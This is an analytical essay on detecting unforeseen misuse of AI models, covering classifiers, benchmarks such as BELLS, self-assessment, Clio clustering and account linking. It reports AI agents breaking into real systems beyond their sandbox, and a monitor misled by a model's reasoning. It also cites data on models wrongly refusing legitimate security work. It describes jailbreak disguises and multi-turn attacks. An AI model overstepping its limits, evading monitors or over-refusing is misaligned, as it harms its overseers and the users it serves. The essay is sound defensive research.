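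When Anthropic eventually reviewed the exchanges, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

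This is reassuring, though how reassuring depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Reading flagged transcripts shows how many flags were correct, but not how many harmful conversations the model missed. The review also searched for harmful biological content, so it could have overlooked a conversation whose importance only an expert would recognise.

Anthropic had anticipated biological misuse and built some of its strongest classifiers for it, but it hadn't listed all the places where people could reach its models. Its February 2026 risk report had separate sections on monitoring its coding agent, proposed code changes and internal use. According to The Next Web, the company later admitted that this report hadn't considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it changed its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*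 (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security-focused reading of the August document, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

The company also disclosed a second failure on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers that could block a reply. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but without the tip it might have taken much longer to find it.

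A misuse classifier that scores requests and replies is of little use when the abuser never asks the model for help. *SesameOp* (2025), by Microsoft's incident-response team, describes a July 2025 investigation at an organisation where intruders had been in the network for several months. Their malware collected its instructions through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that developers used to build chatbots. The intruders needed an inconspicuous place to leave messages, not a model to write them. OpenAI disabled the API key and the account after Microsoft shared its findings.

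### Harms that got a detector later

A company can prohibit a harm long before it can reliably detect it. Anthropic's usage policy already banned designing and developing weapons when the company found people using Claude for conventional weapons projects. The company describes six such cases from the past year and has since launched new classifiers to detect work on weapons and powerful explosives. Alongside the report on these cases, it developed tests to measure how well its models can help develop weapons and locate targets.

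The most serious case involved a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split its work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic found the project through its own investigations into suspected weapons work and doesn't say how long the project had been running.

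In another case, a group of freelancers in Russia began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company stopped by the end of August, so the project ran for at most about three and a half months. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the group were used only for ordinary freelance work, so monitoring any of those eight would have revealed nothing about weapons.

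A guardrail can catch one form of a harm but miss another. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies used 16 Claude accounts for projects that included software to identify and monitor people. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance tools. Writing software that spies on thousands of people is a harm closely related to spying on one person, but it can look like routine programming.

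A ban can have little effect when misuse is detected late. In Mali, one subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban didn't affect it. The group in Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

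The simplest way for a known harm to look unfamiliar is for the request to use a language, format or euphemism that the classifier's training examples didn't include.

### The cases nobody found

Somebody found all of these cases. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel it has identified, so they aren't a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure includes accounts banned for breaking its terms and location rules as well as for harmful use, and it doesn't measure how many harmful accounts remained open.

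A separate Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. A company can learn a lot from such a sample about the abusers it catches. If it then updates its classifiers to look for the same characteristics, it will probably catch more people like them but still miss abusers who behave differently, leaving them out of the next sample too.

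Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by counting a population twice, and a provider could try the same method with abusive accounts. Suppose its classifiers find 60 abusive accounts and investigators working separately find 40, with 20 accounts on both lists. The classifiers found half of the investigators' accounts, so they probably found about half of all abusive accounts, which would put the total at about 120. The two lists contain 80 different accounts, which leaves about 40 undiscovered.

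The estimate works only if the two searches are independent. If investigators start from the classifiers' flags, the lists will overlap more, perhaps by 30 accounts instead of 20. The estimated total then falls to 80 and the number undiscovered to 10, so monitoring looks more complete only because both searches covered the same places. The estimate also omits any abuse that neither search would recognise.

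Outsiders are valuable because they start from different evidence. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a propaganda operation run through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Microsoft's responders started from a victim's network rather than OpenAI's traffic. But outsiders usually discover abuse after the harm has started, and they are more likely to find abuse that leaves visible traces outside the AI company.

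Some unauthorised intrusions in 2026 came from AI developers' own agents, with no malicious user involved. Anthropic identified three such incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, then asked whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. A count of misuse by customers may also miss incidents.

Comparing companies by their published cases would also be misleading. Anthropic supplies most of the detailed examples here, but that may be because it searches harder or discloses more. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of the contractor gap.

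## Can a classifier recognise misuse it was never trained on?

Developers can't test a classifier on misuse that nobody has thought of, but they can approximate this with a held-out test, in which they leave a known kind of misuse out of the training data and measure how much of it the classifier catches. For example, a developer might train a classifier on fraud and weapons and test it on stalking. A looser version of the test compares filters built for particular threats with general language models not trained as filters.

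### General models against specialised filters

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) made this comparison with a benchmark called BELLS. They collected 330 harmful questions, 30 in each of 11 categories: harassment and discrimination, hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, government decision-making, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They added 330 harmless questions and 330 borderline ones.

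They also produced more than 5,000 disguised versions of their questions. Some altered the text itself to defeat filters that rely on ordinary spelling. Others placed the request inside a story or role-play to defeat filters that judge requests by their stated purpose. In a small third group, another language model repeatedly rewrote the request to get it past the target's defences.

The researchers tested five specialised products and six general models. Each general model received only a brief instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

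| System | Direct harmful questions flagged | Disguised harmful questions flagged | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
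| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary table seems to swap the headings of its two detection columns, because the column headed "adversarial" matches the paper's category-by-category results for direct questions. The headings above correct this.

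LLM Guard flagged four in five disguised harmful questions but almost none of the same kind asked openly, so it was evidently reacting to the disguise rather than the harm. This is partly because LLM Guard, like Prompt Guard, was designed to catch jailbreaks. But both products also missed harmful questions in simple encodings, which are disguises too, so they recognised only familiar kinds of jailbreak.

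The best specialised product, NeMo, ran on GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it also relied on a general model. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters more than specialised rules or training for detecting varied misuse.

The general models also missed most of the harmful questions in the expert-advice category. GPT-4 flagged only 30% of them, though it flagged every weapons question, and DeepSeek V3 flagged 3%. Lakera Guard caught 43%, and Llama Guard 4, a Meta moderation model that the researchers tested only on direct questions, caught 47%. Requests for unsafe professional advice probably don't sound malicious, so a model told only to look for "harmful" prompts tends to miss them. A general model therefore has built-in assumptions about what counts as harm, even without a written threat model.

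The comparison is only a partial test of unfamiliar misuse. Many of the questions came from public collections, including one that Anthropic published, so the general models may have seen some of them in training. The models' developers had also trained them to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4 produced the first round of labels, which might have given it a small advantage. The experiments ran in January and February 2025, covered only single messages, and left out the systems that large AI companies use internally.

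The false-positive rates are also probably too low. Harmless questions in the benchmark included what to do about a snake bite and whether the chatbot likes going to the cinema. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) studied 2,390 real interactions from a competition in which students defend computer networks. A language model refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. It was 2.72 times as likely to refuse if the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and it refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. These figures measure a model's refusals rather than a classifier's flags, but a classifier that relies on the same vocabulary would make the same mistakes.

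The general models in BELLS recognised harm better than most of the products did, but they were not accurate enough to block requests on their own, because even a false-positive rate of about 1% is too high when misuse is rare.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

A developer can train a general model to be a better classifier, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers, but training on one subject may make the model worse at noticing others. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

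They trained separate versions of the model on different tasks. One learned from 50,000 synthetic conversations to spot users seeking help with cyber attacks, and another did the same for chemical weapons. A third, chosen as an unrelated comparison, learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each version learned to answer with a single token, 1 or 0.

The main test used transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks. In some of them, the agent also did something dangerous that nobody had requested. The subject matter was therefore different, and the classifier also had to judge the AI's conduct instead of the user's. For comparison, the researchers trained another version on agent transcripts from two environments and tested it on transcripts from two others.

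They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The version trained on cyber attacks achieved 75% of the improvement in AUC that came from training on agent transcripts directly. For example, if the untrained model had an AUC of 0.80 and the version trained on agent transcripts reached 0.92, the cyber version would reach 0.89.

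Of the training subjects, cyber attacks were the most similar to the agents' misconduct, and they helped the most. That is encouraging for new misuse that resembles something in the training data, but it is little evidence about misuse that doesn't. Similarity can also fail to predict which training data will help. In a second test, where classifiers had to find reasoning about a hidden maths problem, training on film reviews worked surprisingly well. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on that data. Some apparent transfer may therefore come from learning to use the scoring format properly rather than from understanding harm better.

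Cyber examples also helped when the researchers had some agent transcripts to train on, and performance was still improving when cyber examples outnumbered transcripts by 14 to 1. A developer with a few cases of a new kind of misuse could therefore train a classifier on them together with a large collection of related older cases, instead of waiting to gather thousands of new ones.

Training also caused two kinds of error, which the paper calls overflowing and sticking. An overflowing classifier applies a broader rule than the one in its prompt. The version trained on cyber attacks began flagging chemical harms and misinformation when asked only about cyber attacks. This might be welcome to a company worried about unforeseen misuse, because the classifier had learned something about harm in general, but it would be a nuisance if the company wanted each classifier to enforce one policy.

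Sticking is more worrying. When the researchers showed the trained model cyber conversations and asked whether the user was French, it tended to answer yes if the conversation was harmful. It was still answering the question it had been trained on. A developer who discovers a new type of misuse and only rewrites the classifier's prompt could therefore get judgements about the old misuse, especially if the new misuse occurs in conversations that resemble the training data.

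Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both errors but slightly reduced accuracy. Doing the classification training first preserved its benefits. Mixing the two sets of examples diluted the classification training, because each classification example contributes only one token to the training signal. In one experiment, there were 3,000 such tokens and about 800 million tokens of ordinary replies.

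The study used one family of models and a few tasks, so the 75% figure may not hold elsewhere. It does show that a classifier trained on a narrow range of examples can generalise beyond them.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic has since tried using the model that held the conversation as the classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's software adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, users don't see the assessment, which has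 run since June 2026 and now covers a large part of Claude's traffic.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model stores the results of its calculations on earlier text in a KV cache, so it can continue without repeating them. For a 20,000-token conversation, a separate classifier has to process all 20,000 tokens, while self-assessment processes only the added instruction and a short answer. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report on the system in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, gives figures of about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% extra computation. A one-sentence explanation would usually take more than ten tokens, so the ten-token figure probably describes a typical harmless conversation.

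The paper contrasts this with the roughly 24% extra computation that Anthropic's earlier safeguards required. That comparison is out of date, because Anthropic's latest cascade for detecting weapons misuse used about a thirtieth of the computation of its first design. Self-assessment may therefore save little or no computation by comparison. Its advantage is that one check can cover every kind of harm Claude knows about, while the cascade looks only for help with weapons.

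On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement between two AI systems, as Business Today reports, but Prothom Alo presents them as the shares of harmful conversations that the system detected.

The difference matters most for unforeseen misuse. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the stronger classifier correctly flags 700 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 700, or 546. Its true recall is 54.6% if it catches none of the other 300, and 84.6% if it catches all of them. In the second case, the test would count the 300 extra catches as false alarms because the stronger classifier missed them.

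Prothom Alo reports a more relevant experiment, in which Anthropic's researchers removed examples of fraud and cyber attacks from the training data and Claude still detected 90% of such threats. The wording is unclear about whether this means 90% of all cases or 90% of those a fully trained version caught. If a fully trained version caught 78% of cases, the second reading would imply about 70%. It is also unclear whether the researchers removed all the fraud and cyber examples or only some.

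On either reading, Claude seems to have applied what it learned about assessing some harms to others. But the researchers removed the other harms only from the assessment training. Claude had read about fraud and hacking during its general training, and its developers had taught it to refuse both. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Claude would respond to a harm that its general training never covered.

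The results from real traffic are more persuasive in one respect, since Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They say it has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone it identified more than 100,000 child sexual abuse-related incidents linked to one customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. Child sexual abuse is a long-recognised harm, so this case shows the value of checking all traffic more than an ability to recognise a new kind of harm.

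Self-assessment is less suitable for blocking misuse as it happens, because it runs after Claude has replied, when the user may already have the answer. Its false-positive rate is also too high. Blocking 1% of harmless conversations would turn away about 20 times as many as Anthropic's latest weapons cascade flagged, which was about 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment to choose conversations for later review and relies on other safeguards to stop harmful replies.

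Even for review, a 1% rate on a busy service would produce far more flags than reviewers could read, so the priority score is essential.

### A judge that shares the defendant's mistakes

A model trained on another model's labels can also learn that model's errors. If the stronger classifier misses a new kind of fraud, a self-assessment trained to agree with it would learn to label that fraud harmless. Raising the agreement from 78% to 100% would make the self-assessment miss exactly the misuse that the stronger classifier misses.

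Martin and Roger's work suggests that a model can at least improve on its own quick judgements. They had a model label examples after reasoning at length, trained it to give the same answers immediately, and repeated the process. After five rounds without any correct labels, the model performed almost as well as one trained on correct labels. This helps with cases a model can work out by thinking longer, but not with harms it would still overlook.

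In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that the model has to review a conversation in which a user may already have deceived it into helping. A small external classifier understands less, but it hasn't played a role or accepted a cover story during the conversation. O'Shei recommends keeping independent controls alongside the model's own assessment.

Anthropic's investigation of its own models' break-ins gives the objection some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models acted on the false description and broke into real systems. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a monitor flagged only 1% of actions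 when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning. The persuasive but mistaken explanation apparently misled the monitor too. A model assessing itself relies on the same context that misled it, so self-assessment could be at least as vulnerable.

BELLS provides some contrary evidence. It asked models separately whether questions were harmful, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, while Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking a model for a separate judgement can therefore identify harmful questions that the model would still answer. But the models made these judgements without first having agreed to help.

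A direct test would have the same model assess conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, once at the end of each conversation and once from a transcript in a new session. If the second assessment caught many more jailbreaks, Anthropic would need to decide whether the extra detection justified rereading every conversation. The company acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it.

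### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a classifier catches every one of *n* harmful test cases. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the classifier misses each case independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

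The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses in 3,000 cases, the upper limit is 0.1%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time. Even at a miss rate of 0.1%, an abuser who could make 1,000 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once.

The same calculation applies to the 133 million contractor exchanges that Anthropic left unfiltered. Staff read only flagged transcripts. If they had also read 3,000 of the other exchanges, chosen at random, and found nothing harmful, the limit of 0.1% would still allow about 133,000 harmful exchanges. To lower the limit to 100 harmful exchanges, they would have to read about 4 million and find nothing harmful.

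The 3/*n* limit applies only when the test cases resemble a random sample of the future cases. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so the formula would put the attack's success rate there below 1.5%. That limit did not hold when Claude operated a computer through its graphical interface, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended reasoning switched on and no added safeguards.

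The attempts weren't independent either. At 17.8% each, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time. The reported figure was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, presumably because some targets resisted repeated attacks while others failed after only a few. When attempts are this closely related, 200 of them provide much less information than 200 independent ones, so 3/*n* gives a limit that is too low.

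Cisco, the networking company, found a similar problem when it compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time in a single message and 11.16% over several. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Some of the 15 models tested, including all three versions of Amazon's Nova, resisted the longer attacks better, so a developer can't estimate the success rate of longer attacks by applying a standard adjustment to the single-message rate. Cisco measured the models' own resistance, but testing a classifier only on single messages, as BELLS did, also leaves its performance against longer attacks unknown.

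A search for past incidents can also miss an entire group of cases. Anthropic's review that found three break-ins by its own models relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. When the company found and scanned that set in August, it discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, which closer reading of the original set could not have revealed.

### Held-out categories, later cases and bug bounties

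Developers can make their tests more like future misuse by changing who or what selects the cases. The easiest method to control is to train the same classifier several times, leaving out a different category each time, and see where it fails. The worst result is more informative than the average, as GPT-4's poor performance on expert advice shows. But the developer chooses the categories, and overlap between them can make a test too easy. A classifier that has never seen an example labelled "fraud" may have seen thousands of phishing emails labelled "cyber attacks".

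Splitting the cases by date removes some of that choice. For example, the developer trains a classifier on misuse discovered before July and tests it on misuse discovered afterwards. The later cases include any changes abusers actually made to their wording, their targets or the products they use. For the test to be fair, the underlying language model must have finished training before July, because otherwise its training data may include news reports about the later cases.

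A test split by date includes only misuse that somebody eventually found, and it may contain very few cases of any new kind. If a classifier caught all 20 cases of a new kind, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. If the existing classifier had helped find those cases, the result would also be too favourable.

Bug bounties are good at finding attack methods that the developer hadn't imagined, because outsiders choose what to try. Anthropic now invites security researchers to report potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It has also proposed a way of grading jailbreaks by severity, because developers and governments have no agreed scale. A count of reports wouldn't show that one severe jailbreak matters more than many trivial ones.

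The 3/*n* formula doesn't suit bounties because it assumes independent trials. Participants sent about 198,000 queries to Anthropic's latest weapons cascade without finding a universal jailbreak, but they learned from each refusal, so 3/198,000 (0.0015%) isn't an upper limit on an abuser's chance of success.

Bounties also reward only the harms that somebody has chosen to include. Anthropic's weapons bounty programme, for example, would have paid nothing to a participant who found a way to run thousands of fake dating profiles on Claude.

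## How can monitoring find misuse that no rule describes?

A provider can't write a rule against misuse it hasn't thought of, but it can examine how people use its model and look for harmful uses. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, a December 2024 article based on interviews with Anthropic's staff, calls this a bottom-up approach. In a top-down approach, a safety team names a harm, such as spam, and builds keyword lists and classifiers to find it. A bottom-up tool groups similar conversations, and people then decide which groups look suspicious.

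### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-documented tools of this kind. It begins by extracting the same attributes, called facets, from every conversation in a sample. A program computes simple facets, such as the number of messages. For the others, a small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user wants overall, in at most two sentences and without names or other proper nouns.

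Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between two lists is a rough measure of how different the requests are. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres among them, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats until little changes. The algorithm tries to minimise

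Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding for conversation *i* and *c*ᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic chooses *k* to suit the size of the sample, and it can run to many thousands.

A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and the 50 most similar ones from outside it to find what sets the cluster apart, then writes a short title and a description without personal details. Claude then groups the clusters under broader headings, and repeats this until only a few dozen remain at the top. Analysts browse the result as a tree or a map. They can colour the map by another facet, for example to see where Claude refuses most often.

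When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system also discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any cluster whose description still reveals private information.

Clustering reduces how much an analyst has to read. If Clio sorted 500,000 conversations into clusters averaging 100 each, an analyst would have 5,000 cluster titles to read, which would take about seven hours at five seconds a title. The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would pay about $4,900 a day to process them all.

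### Testing the clusters

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, each written to fit one of 20 broad categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84% across 18 categories. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid harmful material explains part of the difference, along with overlap between the categories.

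Neither figure measures how well Clio finds categories on its own, because the researchers gave it the correct broad categories and it only had to assign its clusters to them. When they had Clio generate its own categories, they judged the results by inspection. Most were sensible, but Clio put a significant share of the questions about geopolitics under a heading about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems. An analyst worried about political manipulation would have little reason to look there.

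Staff also checked Clio on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main errors came in long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong in it.

To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the output of each stage for a sample of 5,000 conversations. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The test relied on a model to judge other models' work, but that model had rated 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples correctly.

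In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from clusters it was about to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to substantially raise its minimum group sizes. *Urania* (2025) calls Clio's safeguards heuristic and develops a similar analysis with differential privacy, while *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how someone could extract private information from Clio's output.

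These privacy results don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse. For that purpose it keeps clusters of any size and skips the final privacy check.

### What Clio found

Clio's best-known discovery was a spam network. Many accounts were asking Claude for keywords that would help web pages on the same topic rank highly in search engines. A blogger might reasonably ask for the same thing, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Platformer reports that the accounts were grouped together on Clio's map, away from the popular uses of Claude. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, dates the discovery to late September 2024.

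Clio also grouped accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught several of these operations whose formats, according to Tamkin and colleagues, would have evaded a search for matching text.

However, spam, sexual content and resale were all familiar problems, and Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam when Clio found the network. The cases show that Clio can find a known harm arranged in an unexpected way, which is useful because abusers often split their work into innocent-looking pieces. They are weaker evidence that Clio can find a harm nobody has thought of.

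Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected people to use Claude in unforeseen ways. After releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts, but the paper doesn't name any new harm. Before the US elections that year, Anthropic had Claude select conversations that related even loosely to US politics or voting, then used Clio to cluster them. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited.

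Clio's third safety use was to check the existing classifiers. Claude rated each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71 across clusters, but the clusters where they disagreed were the interesting ones.

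Some clusters had many flags but low ratings. The classifiers flagged job seekers' CVs, probably because these contain personal details, as well as routine programming questions about security and networks, and combat statistics for monsters in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. Other clusters had high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

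For this comparison, the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct. The ratings had correlated well with human ratings on 200 conversations (0.84), but a harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed would not stand out, because their ratings would not differ.

Anthropic has since used the tool mostly to study ordinary use. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorted conversations into a standard list of occupational tasks, which is useful for economics but can't reveal kinds of use that the list leaves out. In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company passes the aggregated results to its safety staff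 when such studies find violations of its rules.

### Summarising the summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many users, so it can miss one person whose requests are harmful only when taken together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such people among users who let Claude operate a computer. In the paper's example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

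A record of Claude operating a computer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering the user's intention, any effects in the real world and details such as the language. Another step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on that user's activity. If 300 interactions ran to 100,000 tokens each, they would total 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once, but it could easily read their 300-token summaries, which total 90,000.

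The report sorts the user's activities by type, analyses possible harms and cites particular interactions for a human reviewer to check. It also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person reads the report. The instructions list known harms with examples, but they also tell the model to flag anything plainly harmful that the list omits. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. But, as with self-assessment, the model's general training must already have covered this harm.

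Members of Anthropic's safety team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. At that rate, about six of 300 summaries would be incomplete. A click farm would still be obvious because the same behaviour would appear in the other summaries, but monitoring might miss a project whose purpose showed in only one interaction if the summary of that interaction was incomplete.

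The reports on whole accounts are harder to assess. Reviewers read each report first and opened the underlying prompts only if they agreed that it suggested a violation. Like Anthropic's review of the contractor exchanges, this procedure can reveal false alarms but not missed violations. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable and say the worst behaviour they found outside deliberate tests was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Early users may have done little harm with the feature, or the system may have missed more serious cases.

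### Linking sessions and accounts

A report on one account is of limited use when an abuser has fifty. Anthropic's example from the distillation campaigns is a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are suspicious.

Investigators connect accounts by looking for shared features. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, and their requests followed identical patterns with coordinated timing. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

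Chance links between unrelated accounts are a serious problem on a large service. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If each pair of unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-billion chance of looking connected, the service would wrongly link about 500 pairs. Some shared features are also much weaker evidence than they appear. Hundreds of students might send nearly identical requests from one university network on the evening before an assignment is due. A shared payment card is better evidence, but a family might share one too, so a provider should require several kinds of link before it bans a whole group.

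Investigators can sometimes connect people who share no accounts or tools. Anthropic describes several criminal groups, probably affiliates of a collective called ShinyHunters, that each had their own software and working methods. It concluded from their similar approaches and aims that they belonged to one operation. OpenAI was more cautious about two covert influence operations it traced to China. An account from one had posted images that accounts from the other had shared earlier, but OpenAI judged that this didn't establish a connection.

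OpenAI also investigates and bans accounts in groups. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, and another network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. In a separate case, investigating some AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a much larger Russian influence operation, built around a website of copied academic work. The Hacker News reports that Google's threat intelligence group has identified and disrupted distillation attacks.

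Tools that sort conversations by topic also exist outside Anthropic. Tamkin and colleagues cite two studies, one that identified 25 broad kinds of use in 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and one by OpenAI that identified 66 common uses in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. The first examined how people use AI for searching and complex tasks, and the second examined bias, so neither tested whether clustering can find misuse.

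A provider can link only the activity it can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threats seldom stay on one platform, and that some abusers use different AI models for different stages of their work. Published reports can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI says Anthropic's report on an influence operation allowed it to link the operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company's investigations start from partners' tips and public information as well as from its detection tools.

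### Noticing a change in volume

Misuse can also show up as a change in numbers. Suppose a classifier normally flags about 20 conversations a day for a certain kind of fraud. A single busy day means little, but a count that stays slightly high for a week might mean that a campaign has begun. To detect this, a provider can keep a running sum *S* of the excess:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − 20 − 5).

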